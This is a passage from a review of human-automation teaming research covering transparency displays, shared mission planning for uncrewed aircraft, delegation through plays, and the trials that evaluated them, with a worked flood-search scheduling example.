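High transparency modestly improves how accurately people use advice in this type of task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which used a similar task at the University of Western Australia, gives an effect size of 0.43 from the group's earlier studies, or a little under half a standard deviation. Researchers usually call that small to medium.

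Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether the benefit comes from the extra information or from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to matter most without one. Participants without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely, but it did not improve their decisions. Explanations may be more useful for checking a specific claim than for building an assessment from scratch. If so, a display that proposes a roof and gives the reasons may help the commander more than one that lists facts about every roof.

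### Awareness can improve while trust stays the same

A person can choose the right plan without understanding the situation, and few of the early experiments measured understanding directly. *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (Schmitt, Roth and colleagues, 2018) reports one that did. The team applied Chen's three levels to a prototype assistant that helps a pilot plan missions for several vehicles and sometimes intervenes with its own proposal. Pilots can lose track of the mission if they don't understand such an intervention. In the simulator, participants had better situation awareness and performed better with the transparent design, but their ratings did not confirm any change in trust. Chen was one of the experimenters, so this was not an independent test of the model.

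The trust result isn't necessarily a disappointment. The aim is for people to rely on the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A display that reduced both disuse (ignoring good advice) and misuse (following bad advice) could leave average trust unchanged. The ratings may also not have captured a change in trust that did occur.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured people's awareness in a simulation of a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. They paused the simulation at obstacles to ask questions, much as Endsley does. According to Bhaskara, people were best at understanding the robot's reasoning and predicting its next state when the display showed expected outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, it was no longer significantly better than the simpler ones. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues,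 2017) similarly reports that adding uncertainty did not raise operators' trust any further.

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for every experiment of this kind published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria. Nine measured situation awareness, with mixed results. One of them used both methods described earlier. Awareness improved when the experimenters asked factual questions, but not when participants rated themselves, which suggests that self-ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. Overall, transparency seemed to help people who had to judge proposals or supervise software and step in. The case was weaker for people who only watched.

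Twelve of the 17 studies used participants without relevant expertise, typically students or members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from ten to 176. Experiments with novices can't show whether experienced pilots would get less from an explanation because they already know the reason, or more because they can tell when the reason is wrong.

### When explanations cost time or attention

An explanation takes time to read, and the reader is not looking at anything else meanwhile, but the measured burden has usually been small. Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found a higher workload with more transparency. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, ratings of physical demand rose, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text participants had to read. However, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the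 field, reports that tests of Chen's model found better performance and trust, but also higher workload and slower decisions under some conditions.

The drawbacks of extra information seem to depend more on what it is than on how much there is. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a city while software suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted fewer bad suggestions when the display gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the improvement disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report.

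An intelligence analyst would want to know how old a report was, so leaving out its age is not an obvious remedy. But the display did not indicate what the age implied, and participants seem to have been unsure how to interpret it. A display could instead state that the fog report is an hour old and that fog there usually clears within that time. In another of Wright's experiments, on choosing routes for a squad on foot, people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display gave reasons. They also used more fuel when it gave both reasons and predictions than when it gave reasons alone.

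People can take longer to decide when a plan will run for an hour. They have much less time when two aircraft are converging, so the software should probably act first and explain afterwards, as it did when it cleared the helicopter's path in the flood search. Most experiments have used tasks between these extremes, where a participant handles one decision at a time. A commander with three requests waiting would also have to decide which explanation to read. In 2017, Bhaskara listed the effects of time pressure and added workload among the questions still open.

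Over-reliance is the more serious problem because the person may not notice it. As software becomes more reliable, the people supervising it check it less and are less likely to catch its occasional failures. Transparency is meant to counter this by making checks easier, but a convincing display may lead people to think they don't need to check.

The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators, among the few in the review that used experts. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, and the operators responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the automation reported both what had failed and why. An alert that gave the MQ-9 pilot the cause of an altitude error would apply the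 same principle.

In the third experiment, a software agent ran much of the plant's start-up, and separate screens listed its past and current activities for some operators. These operators detected fewer deviations than those without the screens and checked the plant's own readings less often. The software had a larger role in this experiment and its information was in a different place, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

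## How do people and software build a mission plan together?

Once a commander knows roughly where people are stranded, she has to divide the tasks among the aircraft and put each aircraft's tasks in order, usually under time limits such as battery life or a helicopter's arrival. Software can compare far more plans than a person can, but it can only look for the plan that best meets the goal someone has given it.

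### Two aircraft and three areas

Suppose aircraft A and B must search three areas of the flooded valley, and either aircraft needs ten minutes to search an area. They start from different places, so their travel times in minutes to a first area differ:

| | To area 1 | To area 2 | To area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Aircraft B | 8 | 5 | 9 |

Either aircraft takes 5 minutes to fly between areas 1 and 2, 4 between areas 2 and 3, and 8 between areas 1 and 3. The commander wants the last search to finish as early as possible.

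A simple method is to send each aircraft to its nearest area, then give the remaining area to whichever aircraft is free first. A finishes area 1 at minute 13, and B finishes area 2 at minute 15. A then needs eight minutes to reach area 3, so the search ends at minute 31. Waiting two minutes to send B, which is closer, would have ended it at minute 29.

In the best plan, B skips its nearest area and goes straight to area 3, where it finishes at minute 19. A searches area 1, reaches area 2 at minute 18 and finishes there at minute 28. There are only 24 ways to divide and order three areas between two aircraft, so a person could find this plan by hand. With four aircraft and ten areas there are more than a billion, and planners for problems that large usually settle for a good plan without proving that it is the best.

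Then a caller tells the commander that there are people in area 2. Under the 28-minute plan, the aircraft search that area last. She therefore tells the planner that the search of area 2 must finish by minute 20. The best plan changes again, with A searching area 1 while B searches area 2 and then area 3.

| Plan | Area 1 done | Area 2 done | Area 3 done | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First free aircraft takes the last area | 13 | 15 | 31 | 19.7 |
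| Earliest finish | 13 | 28 | 19 | 20 |
| Earliest finish with area 2 done by minute 20 | 13 | 15 | 29 | 19 |

The whole search now ends one minute later, but area 2 is done 13 minutes sooner. The planner calculated correctly the first time, but its goal was to end the last search as early as possible, which treats all three areas alike. If the goal had been the lowest average finishing time, the planner would have chosen the 29-minute plan even without knowing about the caller.

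The way the commander words her demand also matters. A deadline leaves the planner free to choose the aircraft. If she had instead ordered A to go to area 2 first, the best remaining plan would finish area 2 at minute 16 and the whole search at minute 30, both later than with the deadline. If she had demanded area 2 by minute 14, no plan could have worked, because neither aircraft can finish there before minute 15. A planner needs to report that instead of dropping the demand without telling her.

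### Two planners in one cockpit

A planner that works with a person also has to make sense of half-finished plans. Strenzke and Schulte, of the German armed forces' Bundeswehr University Munich, had a method for this by 2011. *The MMP* describes their planner for a helicopter commander who also directs three uncrewed aircraft. In their simulated missions, the helicopter carries troops across the front line to one of two landing zones, through corridors that open at set times. The uncrewed aircraft scout the route and the landing zone ahead of it.

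The commander builds the plan by giving the aircraft one task at a time, such as scouting a stretch of the route. Meanwhile, two copies of the planner run side by side. One copy, the follower, treats the commander's tasks as fixed and adds whatever is missing to complete the mission, which produces a guess at the plan the commander has in mind. The other copy, the free planner, works only from the mission order. Assistant software can then compare the two plans using a penalty score that combines the risk to people, the risk to aircraft, departures from the mission order and the distance flown.

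In the flood search, suppose the commander has so far entered only one task, sending A to area 2. The follower would complete the plan by sending A on to area 3 and B to area 1, and the search would end at minute 30. The free planner would find the 28-minute plan. To decide whether a gap like this justifies an interruption, Strenzke and Schulte proposed two adjustable settings, one for how much better the free planner's plan must be and one for how long both copies should search before the software compares them. The search time matters because both copies keep improving their plans. In one case the follower had the better plan after 16 seconds, which means that the person's choices had guided the search better than the software's own methods. In the 2011 version, the software offered a complete replacement plan only in special cases.

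The assistant mostly dealt with single tasks. The follower works out when each task must begin, so the assistant can detect when an aircraft is about to run out of tasks. It then announces that the aircraft needs another one, and the commander can ask for a suggestion and accept or reject it. The assistant stays silent as long as the plan is good enough, because Strenzke and Schulte wanted the commander to do the planning and remain responsible for the mission.

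Early in a mission, the planner had to produce about 75 steps for the helicopter, the three uncrewed aircraft and the troops, across about 25 locations. Each copy of the planner ran 12 searches in parallel from different random starting points, and took 20 to 30 seconds to find a plan that its developers considered satisfactory.

Strenzke and Schulte acknowledged several weaknesses in the planner. It sometimes chose visibly roundabout routes, because shortening a route counted for little compared with goals such as avoiding a threatened landing site. It planned from scratch after every change, so a small change in the situation could produce a very different plan. If the time limits made a mission impossible, the search continued until a timer stopped it, and the commander could learn only that the planner had found nothing yet, not that her demand was impossible.

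### Pilots who planned for bad luck

Four German Army helicopter pilots tried the system first. In questionnaires, they said its suggestions for extra tasks were fairly useful and slightly lowered their workload. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) reports the main trial, held in May 2011 with eight pilots who had 830 to 5,100 flying hours. After two days of training, each pilot commanded two simulated missions of 30 to 45 minutes, one with the assistant and one without it.

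The assistant did not measurably improve the scouting. Strenzke compared how long the helicopter flew over ground that no aircraft had photographed, how far ahead the aircraft scouted and how old their pictures were, and found no significant differences. But the pilots felt less time pressure with the assistant and better recalled which tasks each aircraft had been given, although they were already good at this without it. Overall workload ratings showed no clear effect. The trial had only eight pilots, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

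The trial also allowed a comparison between planning with and without a person. Each time a commander entered a task, the follower and a free planner both tried to find a plan, and 395 of these requests produced at least one. In 117 of them only the free planner found a plan before the next request, and in 43 only the follower did. The free planner's plans also scored better on average, by about 4,500 points on a scale where lower is better and a good plan could score minus 10,000. The pilots' choices usually made the plans worse by the software's measure.

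Most of the time, however, the pilots sent two aircraft along the main route and one along an alternative route in case the main one was blocked. The cost score could not reflect the value of this precaution. The planner did not account for probabilities, so it put as many aircraft as possible on the main route.

Suppose that scouting the alternative route adds two minutes to every mission and saves ten minutes when the main route is blocked. The precaution is then worthwhile if the main route is blocked more than one time in five. A planner that assumes no surprises treats the chance of a blockage as zero, so it always counts the third aircraft as wasted.

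In all four versions of the trial mission, the pilots met a threat at their preferred landing zone or corridor, so their caution suited those missions. Strenzke concluded that leaving such judgements to the person was workable. The evidence for this is that the pilots accepted the arrangement. No crew flew a mission entirely on automatic plans, so the trial can't show whether the pilots' plans were safer.

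The pilots rated advice about single tasks at +1.7 for making sense, on a scale from −3 to +3. Advice to replace the whole plan got only +0.3, and the four pilots who rated it disagreed widely because some of the proposed plans were very poor. In one, the helicopter neither picked the soldiers up nor dropped them off, leaving them to walk, and the pilots had no way to find out why. The developers had penalized marching heavily in the plan's score and had barred troops from crossing the front line on foot. But in some missions, a follow-up order moved soldiers between two places that were both in hostile territory, where the bar did not apply. The plan was therefore valid under the software's rules despite its poor score, and the search had not found a better-scoring one in time.

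Strenzke noticed that some pilots rejected most suggestions, including helpful ones, while others accepted suggestions that were plainly second-best. He did not measure trust, however. On average, pilots would tolerate nearly two minutes of computing before the mission, but only about 35 seconds when replanning over hostile territory. The planner took 20 to 30 seconds, which left little time for a second attempt during replanning.

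### An assistant that does more in a crisis

The Munich group's later assistant, which Schmitt, Roth and colleagues used in their transparency experiment, offers three levels of help. The silent mode only corrects errors in the plan. The incremental mode also proposes changes one step at a time. The extensive mode can propose a new helicopter route and tasks for several uncrewed aircraft at once. The designers wanted the assistant to intervene as little and as late as possible, because a pilot who does less of the planning may lose track of the plan. They also wanted it to accept a good enough plan instead of pressing for the best one.

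The group tested it in a helicopter simulator with eight German military pilots, one serving and seven former, in four crews of two. One pilot flew, and the other planned for the helicopter and three uncrewed aircraft. After two days of training, each crew flew five missions averaging about 46 minutes. The software chose its mode based on the type of situation, and it could move to a higher mode based on a separate estimate of the pilot's workload.

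| Situation | Usual mode | What the pilots did with the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before takeoff | Silent | Rejected or ignored all of them, in the 6 of 20 cases where high workload had triggered any |
| A new threat on the route | Incremental | Accepted 13 of 18 |
| A new mission objective | Extensive | Accepted them in 90% of cases |

Before takeoff, pilots have time and usually have a plan in mind, so suggestions interrupt them. One pilot would have preferred a complete plan at the start, and the others preferred no suggestions. When the objective changes in flight, the old plan is of little use and pilots have no time to build a new one, so a complete proposal saves the most work. Some pilots also wanted larger proposals when a new threat appeared, so they could correct the helicopter's route and an aircraft's scouting task in one step.

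These figures show that the pilots accepted the help, but not that the resulting plans were better. Every crew flew the missions in the same order, and there was no comparison run without the assistant. Each mode was also used in a different kind of situation, so the effect of a large proposal can't be separated from that of a sudden change of objective. The pilots' main complaint was that some proposals were hard to understand, especially those about places outside the visible part of the map.

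### Fewer clicks, the same number of targets

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* compared manual planning with planning shared between people and software. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, who worked at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, in China and at the arms company BAE Systems, recruited 40 people from university departments and put them in pairs. One person in each pair assigned tasks to six simulated aircraft while the other watched the aircraft's cameras for 20 hidden targets. Each pair did four runs of up to ten minutes, two with manual planning and two with shared planning. In one run of each kind, three aircraft dropped out at unexpected times.

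The shared version used an algorithm called max-sum, in which aircraft and tasks exchange numerical messages. A task's message to an aircraft lists, for each choice the aircraft could make, the best total value that the task and the other aircraft could achieve. The aircraft adds up the messages from all its possible tasks and picks the choice with the highest total. When an operator assigns an aircraft to a task by hand, the software deletes that aircraft's links to all other tasks, and the other aircraft redistribute the work around that assignment. In the flood search, the commander could fix A to area 2 this way, losing the minute worked out above, but she could not specify a deadline.

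The pairs found about as many targets with shared planning as without it, but did much less work. The planning operator clicked about 32 fewer times in the runs with drop-outs, and assigned aircraft by hand about five times per run instead of about 25. After drop-outs, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with shared planning and 2.6 without it. That difference was statistically significant only for tasks that involved flying to a single point, and results varied widely between pairs.

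Workload, measured with the NASA questionnaire, followed a different pattern:

| | Manual planning | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|
| No drop-outs | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drop-outs | 31.0 | 29.9 |

When nothing went wrong, shared planning felt like more work, even though it took fewer clicks. One participant described watching the software's next allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure". Participants also complained that the software did not account for which tasks mattered most and did not avoid areas they had already searched. When they corrected one aircraft, the software reassigned the others, and sometimes they had to correct those assignments too. Ramchurn and colleagues summarise their results as lower workload and better performance in replanning, which is generous given that the workload scores after drop-outs differ by about one point.

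The order of the runs weakens the comparison between missions with and without drop-outs, because every pair did the run with drop-outs straight after the one without, and performance fell as people tired. The comparison between manual and shared planning is more reliable because half of the pairs started with each method.

Some participants sent two aircraft to an important area so that if one was lost, the software would pass its task to the other. These participants were students using a different planner, but they took the same precaution as the army aviators in the Munich study. Other participants asked for a way to tell the software in advance what to do if a particular aircraft dropped out. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that designers let people invent tactics from a few simple functions instead of trying to build every such contingency into the algorithm.

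### When do people's changes improve a plan?

People can help most where the planner does not look far enough ahead. A group at MIT built a simulator in which one operator directs four uncrewed vehicles (two aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft) that search for moving targets, track them and attack the hostile ones. The vehicles divide the tasks by auction. Each one bids how much a task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. This takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. When the vehicles have spare time they search for new targets, but they look only four waypoints ahead, so they can keep searching nearby areas and neglect a distant corner. The operator can add a search task there, but she cannot choose which vehicle does it.

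In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared operators who collaborated with this planner to one who accepted every plan it proposed. Over 27 runs, that operator never added a search task. The collaborating operators changed about 30% of the proposed plans.

| Measure | Effect of collaborating operators |
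|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more in every condition |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more when prompts to replan came every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant gain at 120 seconds |
| Time on target (tracking) | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The pattern makes sense because guessing where hidden targets might be helps find them, and the operators could make such guesses beyond the planner's range. Tracking a known target depends on timing return visits, which the software already did well.

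The 50% gain shows what good operators can add, and an average operator would probably add less. Cummings and colleagues started with 31 people but included in the comparison only the nine who responded to the prompts to replan as instructed, and those nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. The experiment also can't separate the value of editing plans from that of adding search tasks, since the obedient operator did neither. In addition, the simulated vehicles could not be lost. In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) took a system of this kind outdoors with several real vehicles to examine the effects of uncertainty and breakdowns.

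Operators can also change the planner's goal, much as the commander in the flood search switched from the earliest finish to the lowest average. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this in the same MIT simulator in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Their planner scored plans on five quantities: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. They divided 30 participants among three versions of the controls. The first had a fixed goal, the second let the operator make one quantity the top priority, and the third let the operator tick any combination. Chosen quantities had a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless chosen, so that the planner never scheduled an attack the operator had not called for. Operators could only turn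 priorities on or off, not set the weights themselves, because people who adjust a number from a starting value tend to move it too little.

Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one in which the orders changed every five minutes, for instance from covering as much ground as possible to tracking every known target closely. The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, targets tracked or hostile targets destroyed, even though changing orders seem an ideal case for an adjustable goal.

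The people with tick-boxes did answer questions about the mission more accurately than those with a fixed goal, and they were better at correcting the labels of targets they had first marked as unknown. They also had more mental capacity to spare, and rated their own performance and confidence highest. Setting the goals may have led them to think about what the vehicles were doing. The group that could choose only one priority had to change it more often, presumably because most orders involve more than one aim.

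Letting people adjust a planner's goal can also produce plans that score worse on the assigned objectives. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before takeoff. The instructions were to hit the most valuable targets in the least time. Participants could sometimes adjust how heavily the planner weighted five factors, including risk and distance. The version without adjustments produced the best plans, judged by target value and time. Yet participants trusted the adjustable version more and rated it highest. They had weighed risk and distance according to their own tolerance, although the instructions had not asked them to.

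Whether those six people made the plans worse depends on whether the instructions covered everything that mattered. If a real commander would also want to limit risk, the participants may have improved the plans in a way the experiment did not score. If she had already weighed the risk and chosen speed, they were overruling her. The same question applies to the Munich pilots. An experiment can answer it only by flying the competing plans through missions that include surprises and comparing the outcomes.

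Some changes make a plan worse by any standard. An operator may specify a method when a deadline would be enough, like the commander who sends A to area 2, or accept a poor suggestion out of habit. She may also undo the software's allocation faster than it can settle. Clare and colleagues report that when people guided software for routing delivery vehicles, their interventions improved the results, but some people were much better at it than others. An organisation that lets operators edit plans probably needs to train them to recognise which parts are worth editing.

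### Could the planner learn from its operators?

If operators keep changing plans in the same way, a planner that learned the pattern would save them effort. None of the Munich, Southampton or MIT planners learned such patterns during a mission. Their developers set the goals, and the Munich team adjusted its cost scores by hand to suit the pilots.

Strenzke asked his eight pilots to rate how much various aims mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Scouting the main landing zone and the helicopter's route each averaged about 82. An alternative landing zone averaged 60, and keeping the uncrewed aircraft's routes short only 18. A developer could copy these weights into the cost score, but the pilots disagreed so much that a planner tuned to their average might suit none of them. For example, keeping to the corridors' opening times averaged 32 with a standard deviation of 40, so some pilots considered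 it important and others hardly cared.

Software could instead learn the weights from people's choices by adjusting them until the plans people pick score higher than those they turn down. But one choice can have several explanations. When the flood commander prefers the 29-minute plan to the 28-minute one, she may care about average finishing times, or she may know that there are people in area 2 today. If the software picked the wrong explanation, it would rush to area 2 needlessly in the next flood. Asking her would resolve this but would interrupt her. People also sometimes accept poor suggestions, as some of the Munich pilots did, and a planner that treated their acceptance as approval would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

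Strenzke saw a deeper limit after the episode with the marching soldiers. The planner applied the same search procedure to every problem, whatever its structure, while a pilot could see within seconds how to solve this one. He thought the ultimate remedy would be for a person to teach the machine, during operations, how to approach a given kind of problem, but he said this capability did not yet exist. Ramchurn and colleagues proposed something more modest, a library of ready-made plans that the software adapts to the situation. People would still write the plans, and the software would only have to learn which one fits.

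### Planning displays for the cockpit

Two recent German designs address how a pilot and a planner might work together when there are many more aircraft. Neither had yet been tested with its intended pilots.

*Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) describes a concept for a combat helicopter, developed at the same Munich institute as the earlier planners. The pilot picks a tactic from a short menu, such as reconnaissance of an area or a coordinated attack. The software then chooses the vehicles, divides the work and sets details such as speed. The pilot approves the plan, adjusts it or asks for another. In an attack, the pilot must also confirm that each target is a threat, and afterwards that it has been destroyed.

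They define the software's job as finding the allocation A of tasks T₁ to Tₘ to vehicles U₁ to Uₙ that has the highest probability of success, P(A). This goal, unlike minimizing finishing time, can justify sending two vehicles to one place. If each of two aircraft has a 60% chance of spotting a person in an area, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one spots the person is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The pilot can also keep some aircraft out of the automatic plan for use elsewhere, which would give pilots like those in the 2011 trial a direct way to hold one in reserve.

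*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that the German Aerospace Center developed with fighter pilots, for a fighter pilot who manages several uncrewed aircraft. The main concern was how to show a complicated plan at a glance. The plan's expected success rate appears at the top. Below it, one bar shows how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and another shows risk. Small icons under the bars cover matters such as timing, the use of resources and the danger to the pilot's own aircraft. The icons are grey when all is well and turn yellow or red as problems grow. The pilot can open any icon for details, such as a timeline of every aircraft's tasks.

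When the current plan has a problem, the display shows alternatives next to it. In the published example, eight uncrewed aircraft are to attack an airfield, and an unexpected missile launcher appears near the runway. The planner offers two new plans, and the pilot can see both on the map and compare their scores. Choosing between plans works well when none is best by every measure, such as when one is more likely to hit the targets and another is more likely to bring the aircraft home.

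The single percentage at the top may hide important differences between plans. In another example, a plan meets 60% of the objectives, has a risk of 80% and has an overall success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall rate as the sum of the two measures but do not give a formula. The 40% would fit an average of 60% and 20%, where 20% is 100% minus the risk. If that is the rule, a plan that meets 90% of the objectives at 50% risk scores 70%, and so does one that meets 70% of them at 30% risk. A pilot who looked only at the top figure would think the two plans equal. The rule would also fix how much risk counts, which the operators in earlier experiments wanted to decide for themselves.

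The figure may be hard to calculate for some planners. Mendes Pedro and Schulte point out that when vehicles divide up the work among themselves, as in the MIT auctions, their separate solutions may be so different that nobody can define a measure of success for the whole team. A central planner avoids this problem but takes longer as the number of vehicles grows.

Airline and drone pilots accurately spotted abnormal conditions when they used displays with similar icons in simulators, but judging a plan is a different skill. Ernst and colleagues intend to evaluate the new display with fighter pilots next. A useful trial would include some high-scoring plans that the pilots should reject, as Mercado's experiment did.

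## How does a person delegate tasks to vehicles and take them back?

Delegation continues after a plan is approved, because the commander may want to change the task while the vehicles are carrying it out, or stop it and take a vehicle back.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the flood commander hears that people are stranded at a campsite. She asks the software for a thermal search of the site that finishes before the rescue boats arrive at 9:30 and keeps the aircraft below the helicopter. Her request sets the goal and some limits, and the software chooses the aircraft and routes.

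The software then shows her how it has interpreted the order. It outlines the campsite on the map, picks aircraft 2 and 3, predicts that they will finish at 9:22 and lists the height limit. She notices that the outline leaves out the pitches by the river, and stretches it to include them. A misunderstanding is easier to fix before anyone has acted on it, which is also why pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. She approves the corrected version, and the aircraft leave.

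While they fly, the software compares their progress with the order. A headwind pushes the expected finish to 9:35, so the software warns her that the search will miss the deadline and offers a third aircraft. She is still considering this when a caller reports a child in the water downstream, and she pulls aircraft 3 out of the search.

Her original order did not cover this. Aircraft 2 might search the whole campsite alone or only its own half. If the sensor operator takes over the camera on aircraft 3, the software may or may not still be flying the aircraft. Once the child is safe, someone has to return control of the aircraft to the planner, which needs a record of what the aircraft did in the meantime and how much battery it has left.

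### Calling and adjusting a play

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, and Raja Parasuraman, who had helped to split automation into four stages, wanted people to be able to instruct software as they would a capable colleague. A manager can assign a job in one sentence or explain it in detail, depending on the time available and how much the details matter. They took the idea of a play, a named and pre-built group task, from team sport, where a captain can call a complicated move with one word because the team has already practised it.

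A play consists of smaller tasks. An area search, for example, might involve flying to the area, dividing it, sweeping each part, reporting what the cameras find and flying home. Each task has settings, such as height, sensor and spacing between sweeps, and each setting has a default value. If the commander names only the play and the place, the software uses the defaults and works out the rest.

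She adjusts the play by setting the parts she cares about. She might require thermal cameras, exclude aircraft 4 or have the river bank searched first. The software must fill in the rest without breaking her conditions. She can also specify one part, such as the sweep of the river bank, turn by turn. She decides how much to delegate each time she calls a play, so designers don't have to decide this in advance.

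The drawback is that someone has to design a play before anyone can call it. If the flood strands cattle on a railway embankment, "area search" may not fit, and the commander has to assemble a plan from smaller tasks. Everyone also has to know what a play includes. A helicopter pilot who thinks an area search ends when the aircraft leave the area won't expect to meet them on their way home.

### A control station built around plays

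The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a control station from which one operator directs air, ground and sea vehicles defending a simulated military base. To watch a building, the operator chooses a surveillance play and selects the building on a map. A software agent recommends a vehicle, taking account of travel time, fuel and weather, and other software finds a route around no-fly zones. If the operator selects a boat, the menu shows only plays a boat can carry out.

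The operator can edit a play while it is running, for instance by changing an aircraft's waiting pattern to a figure of eight. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes software that monitors each play and alerts the operator if a vehicle will not arrive on time.

For the main evaluation, the laboratory recruited eight people with relevant military experience, six of whom had piloted uncrewed aircraft. They trained for a day and ran four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a station that represented existing technology and had no plays. IMPACT gave them 12 vehicles and 25 plays. With IMPACT, they performed better on several mission measures, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks and rated the system as more usable. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies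 (Impact)*, concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the plays, because IMPACT also recommended vehicles, explained its plans and kept a list of tasks, any of which might have helped. A separate sensor operator interpreted the camera pictures, so the result covers moving and assigning 12 vehicles, which is only part of a crew's work.

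A military trial in Australia collected seven experts' opinions on AIM, a related station that also creates plays. Pongracic reports in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* that six of them thought AIM had great value for future operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven expected it to speed up responses to new events. One added that operators would need more practice to build trust and learn its nuances. These predictions, made after a short period of use, agree with the IMPACT results but don't add a measurement.

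In the IMPACT evaluation, operators called only three plays by voice, and two operators did not confirm theirs straight away. They left the draft open while they called other plays, and the spoken plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. While a draft is open, an operator could easily believe that the vehicle is already on its way. A display should probably make unapproved orders look very different from active ones, and remind the operator if a draft has been waiting for more than about a minute.

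### Who takes the next task?

Besides calling plays, IMPACT's operators handled messages that arrived throughout a mission, such as reports of an unidentified boat or questions about how long a vehicle would take to reach a gate. The station's Task Manager turned these messages into a list, with the steps each event required and a button that opened the right play.

Follow-up work on the Task Manager considered how the operator and a software agent might divide this list. A person can notice a task and start on it, but an agent needs a rule for when to begin. The researchers used a "working agreement", which sets out in advance which tasks the agent will take and under what conditions. Under such an agreement, the flood service's agent might answer every question about arrival times, send an aircraft to photograph a road if the aircraft has more than half its battery left, and ask before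 moving any aircraft that is searching for people.

A working agreement lets people and software settle the division of tasks before the mission, when the operator has time to think about it. The Munich group's assistant instead decided how much help to give based on the situation and the pilot's workload at the time, which can adapt better but is harder to predict. However, the operator has to remember a working agreement, and two hours into a flood she may not recall whether the agent is handling the road photographs. A task list that shows who is doing each task removes the need to remember.

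### One jet or the whole team

Fighter pilots have less time for lists and menus than someone at a desk. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes a test of delegation with eight experienced German Air Force airmen, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado, in the Munich institute's fast-jet simulator. Each flew a crewed fighter and directed uncrewed combat aircraft from a screen showing a map and a timeline of every aircraft's tasks.

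The pilot could hand over a task in four ways:

| The pilot assigns the task to | The pilot fixes | The planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| The team | The task | Which aircraft does it, and when |
| One aircraft | The task and the aircraft | Where it fits in that aircraft's schedule |
| A place in one aircraft's schedule | The task, the aircraft and the order | The exact timing |
| An exact time | The task, the aircraft and the start time | How to fit the other tasks around it |

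After each change, the planner also rescheduled any tasks that depended on the changed one. In the flood search, suppose aircraft 2 must photograph a bridge before a ground vehicle crosses it. If the commander gives aircraft 2 another job first, the photograph will be late, so the planner delays the crossing. Without a planner, she has to notice the conflict herself.

Pilots delegated tasks in four missions, two with the planner and two by hand. They were 0.9 seconds faster on average with the planner, excluding delegations that took longer than 20 seconds. Most of the excluded delegations were by hand, so the average probably understates the benefit. The slow delegations mainly involved tasks that other tasks depended on, and the planner saved significantly more time on those tasks.

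Pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two with the planner. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds by hand and about 20 seconds with the planner, which pointed out the conflict directly. A difference of one error can't establish Heilemann and his colleagues' claim that the planner reduces the potential for error. The faster correction is more convincing, though five errors are too few for a statistical test.

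Some jobs needed several aircraft, such as finding a target, attacking it and checking the damage. Pilots used a single team task for 81% of these and assigned each part separately for the rest. The team tasks were 9.5 seconds faster on average. Pilots later moved nine of the 105 individual aircraft tasks these produced to a different aircraft. The planner had assigned all nine to the pilot's own jet, and the three pilots did not want to do them. Moving a task uses up some of the time saved, so the planner would do better to ask beforehand which tasks a pilot wants to keep.

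Most pilots preferred to choose where a single task went in an aircraft's schedule, although a few often left this to the planner. The researchers took this as a sign that the pilots weren't overloaded, since otherwise they would have handed more decisions to the team. The pilots may also have liked keeping control, or not trusted the planner's choices for single tasks.

The pilots then flew six longer missions and completed them all. They trusted the uncrewed aircraft so much that they monitored them very little. That was reasonable in a simulator where the aircraft did not fail, and Heilemann and colleagues want to add failures in later studies. The simulator also automated much of the radar and aircraft systems work that a pilot might otherwise have had to do. Even so, the researchers thought that delegation might take too long in the most urgent situations, when the planner would have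 to suggest something itself. They call their method suitable for real operations, but they also had a patent pending on it.

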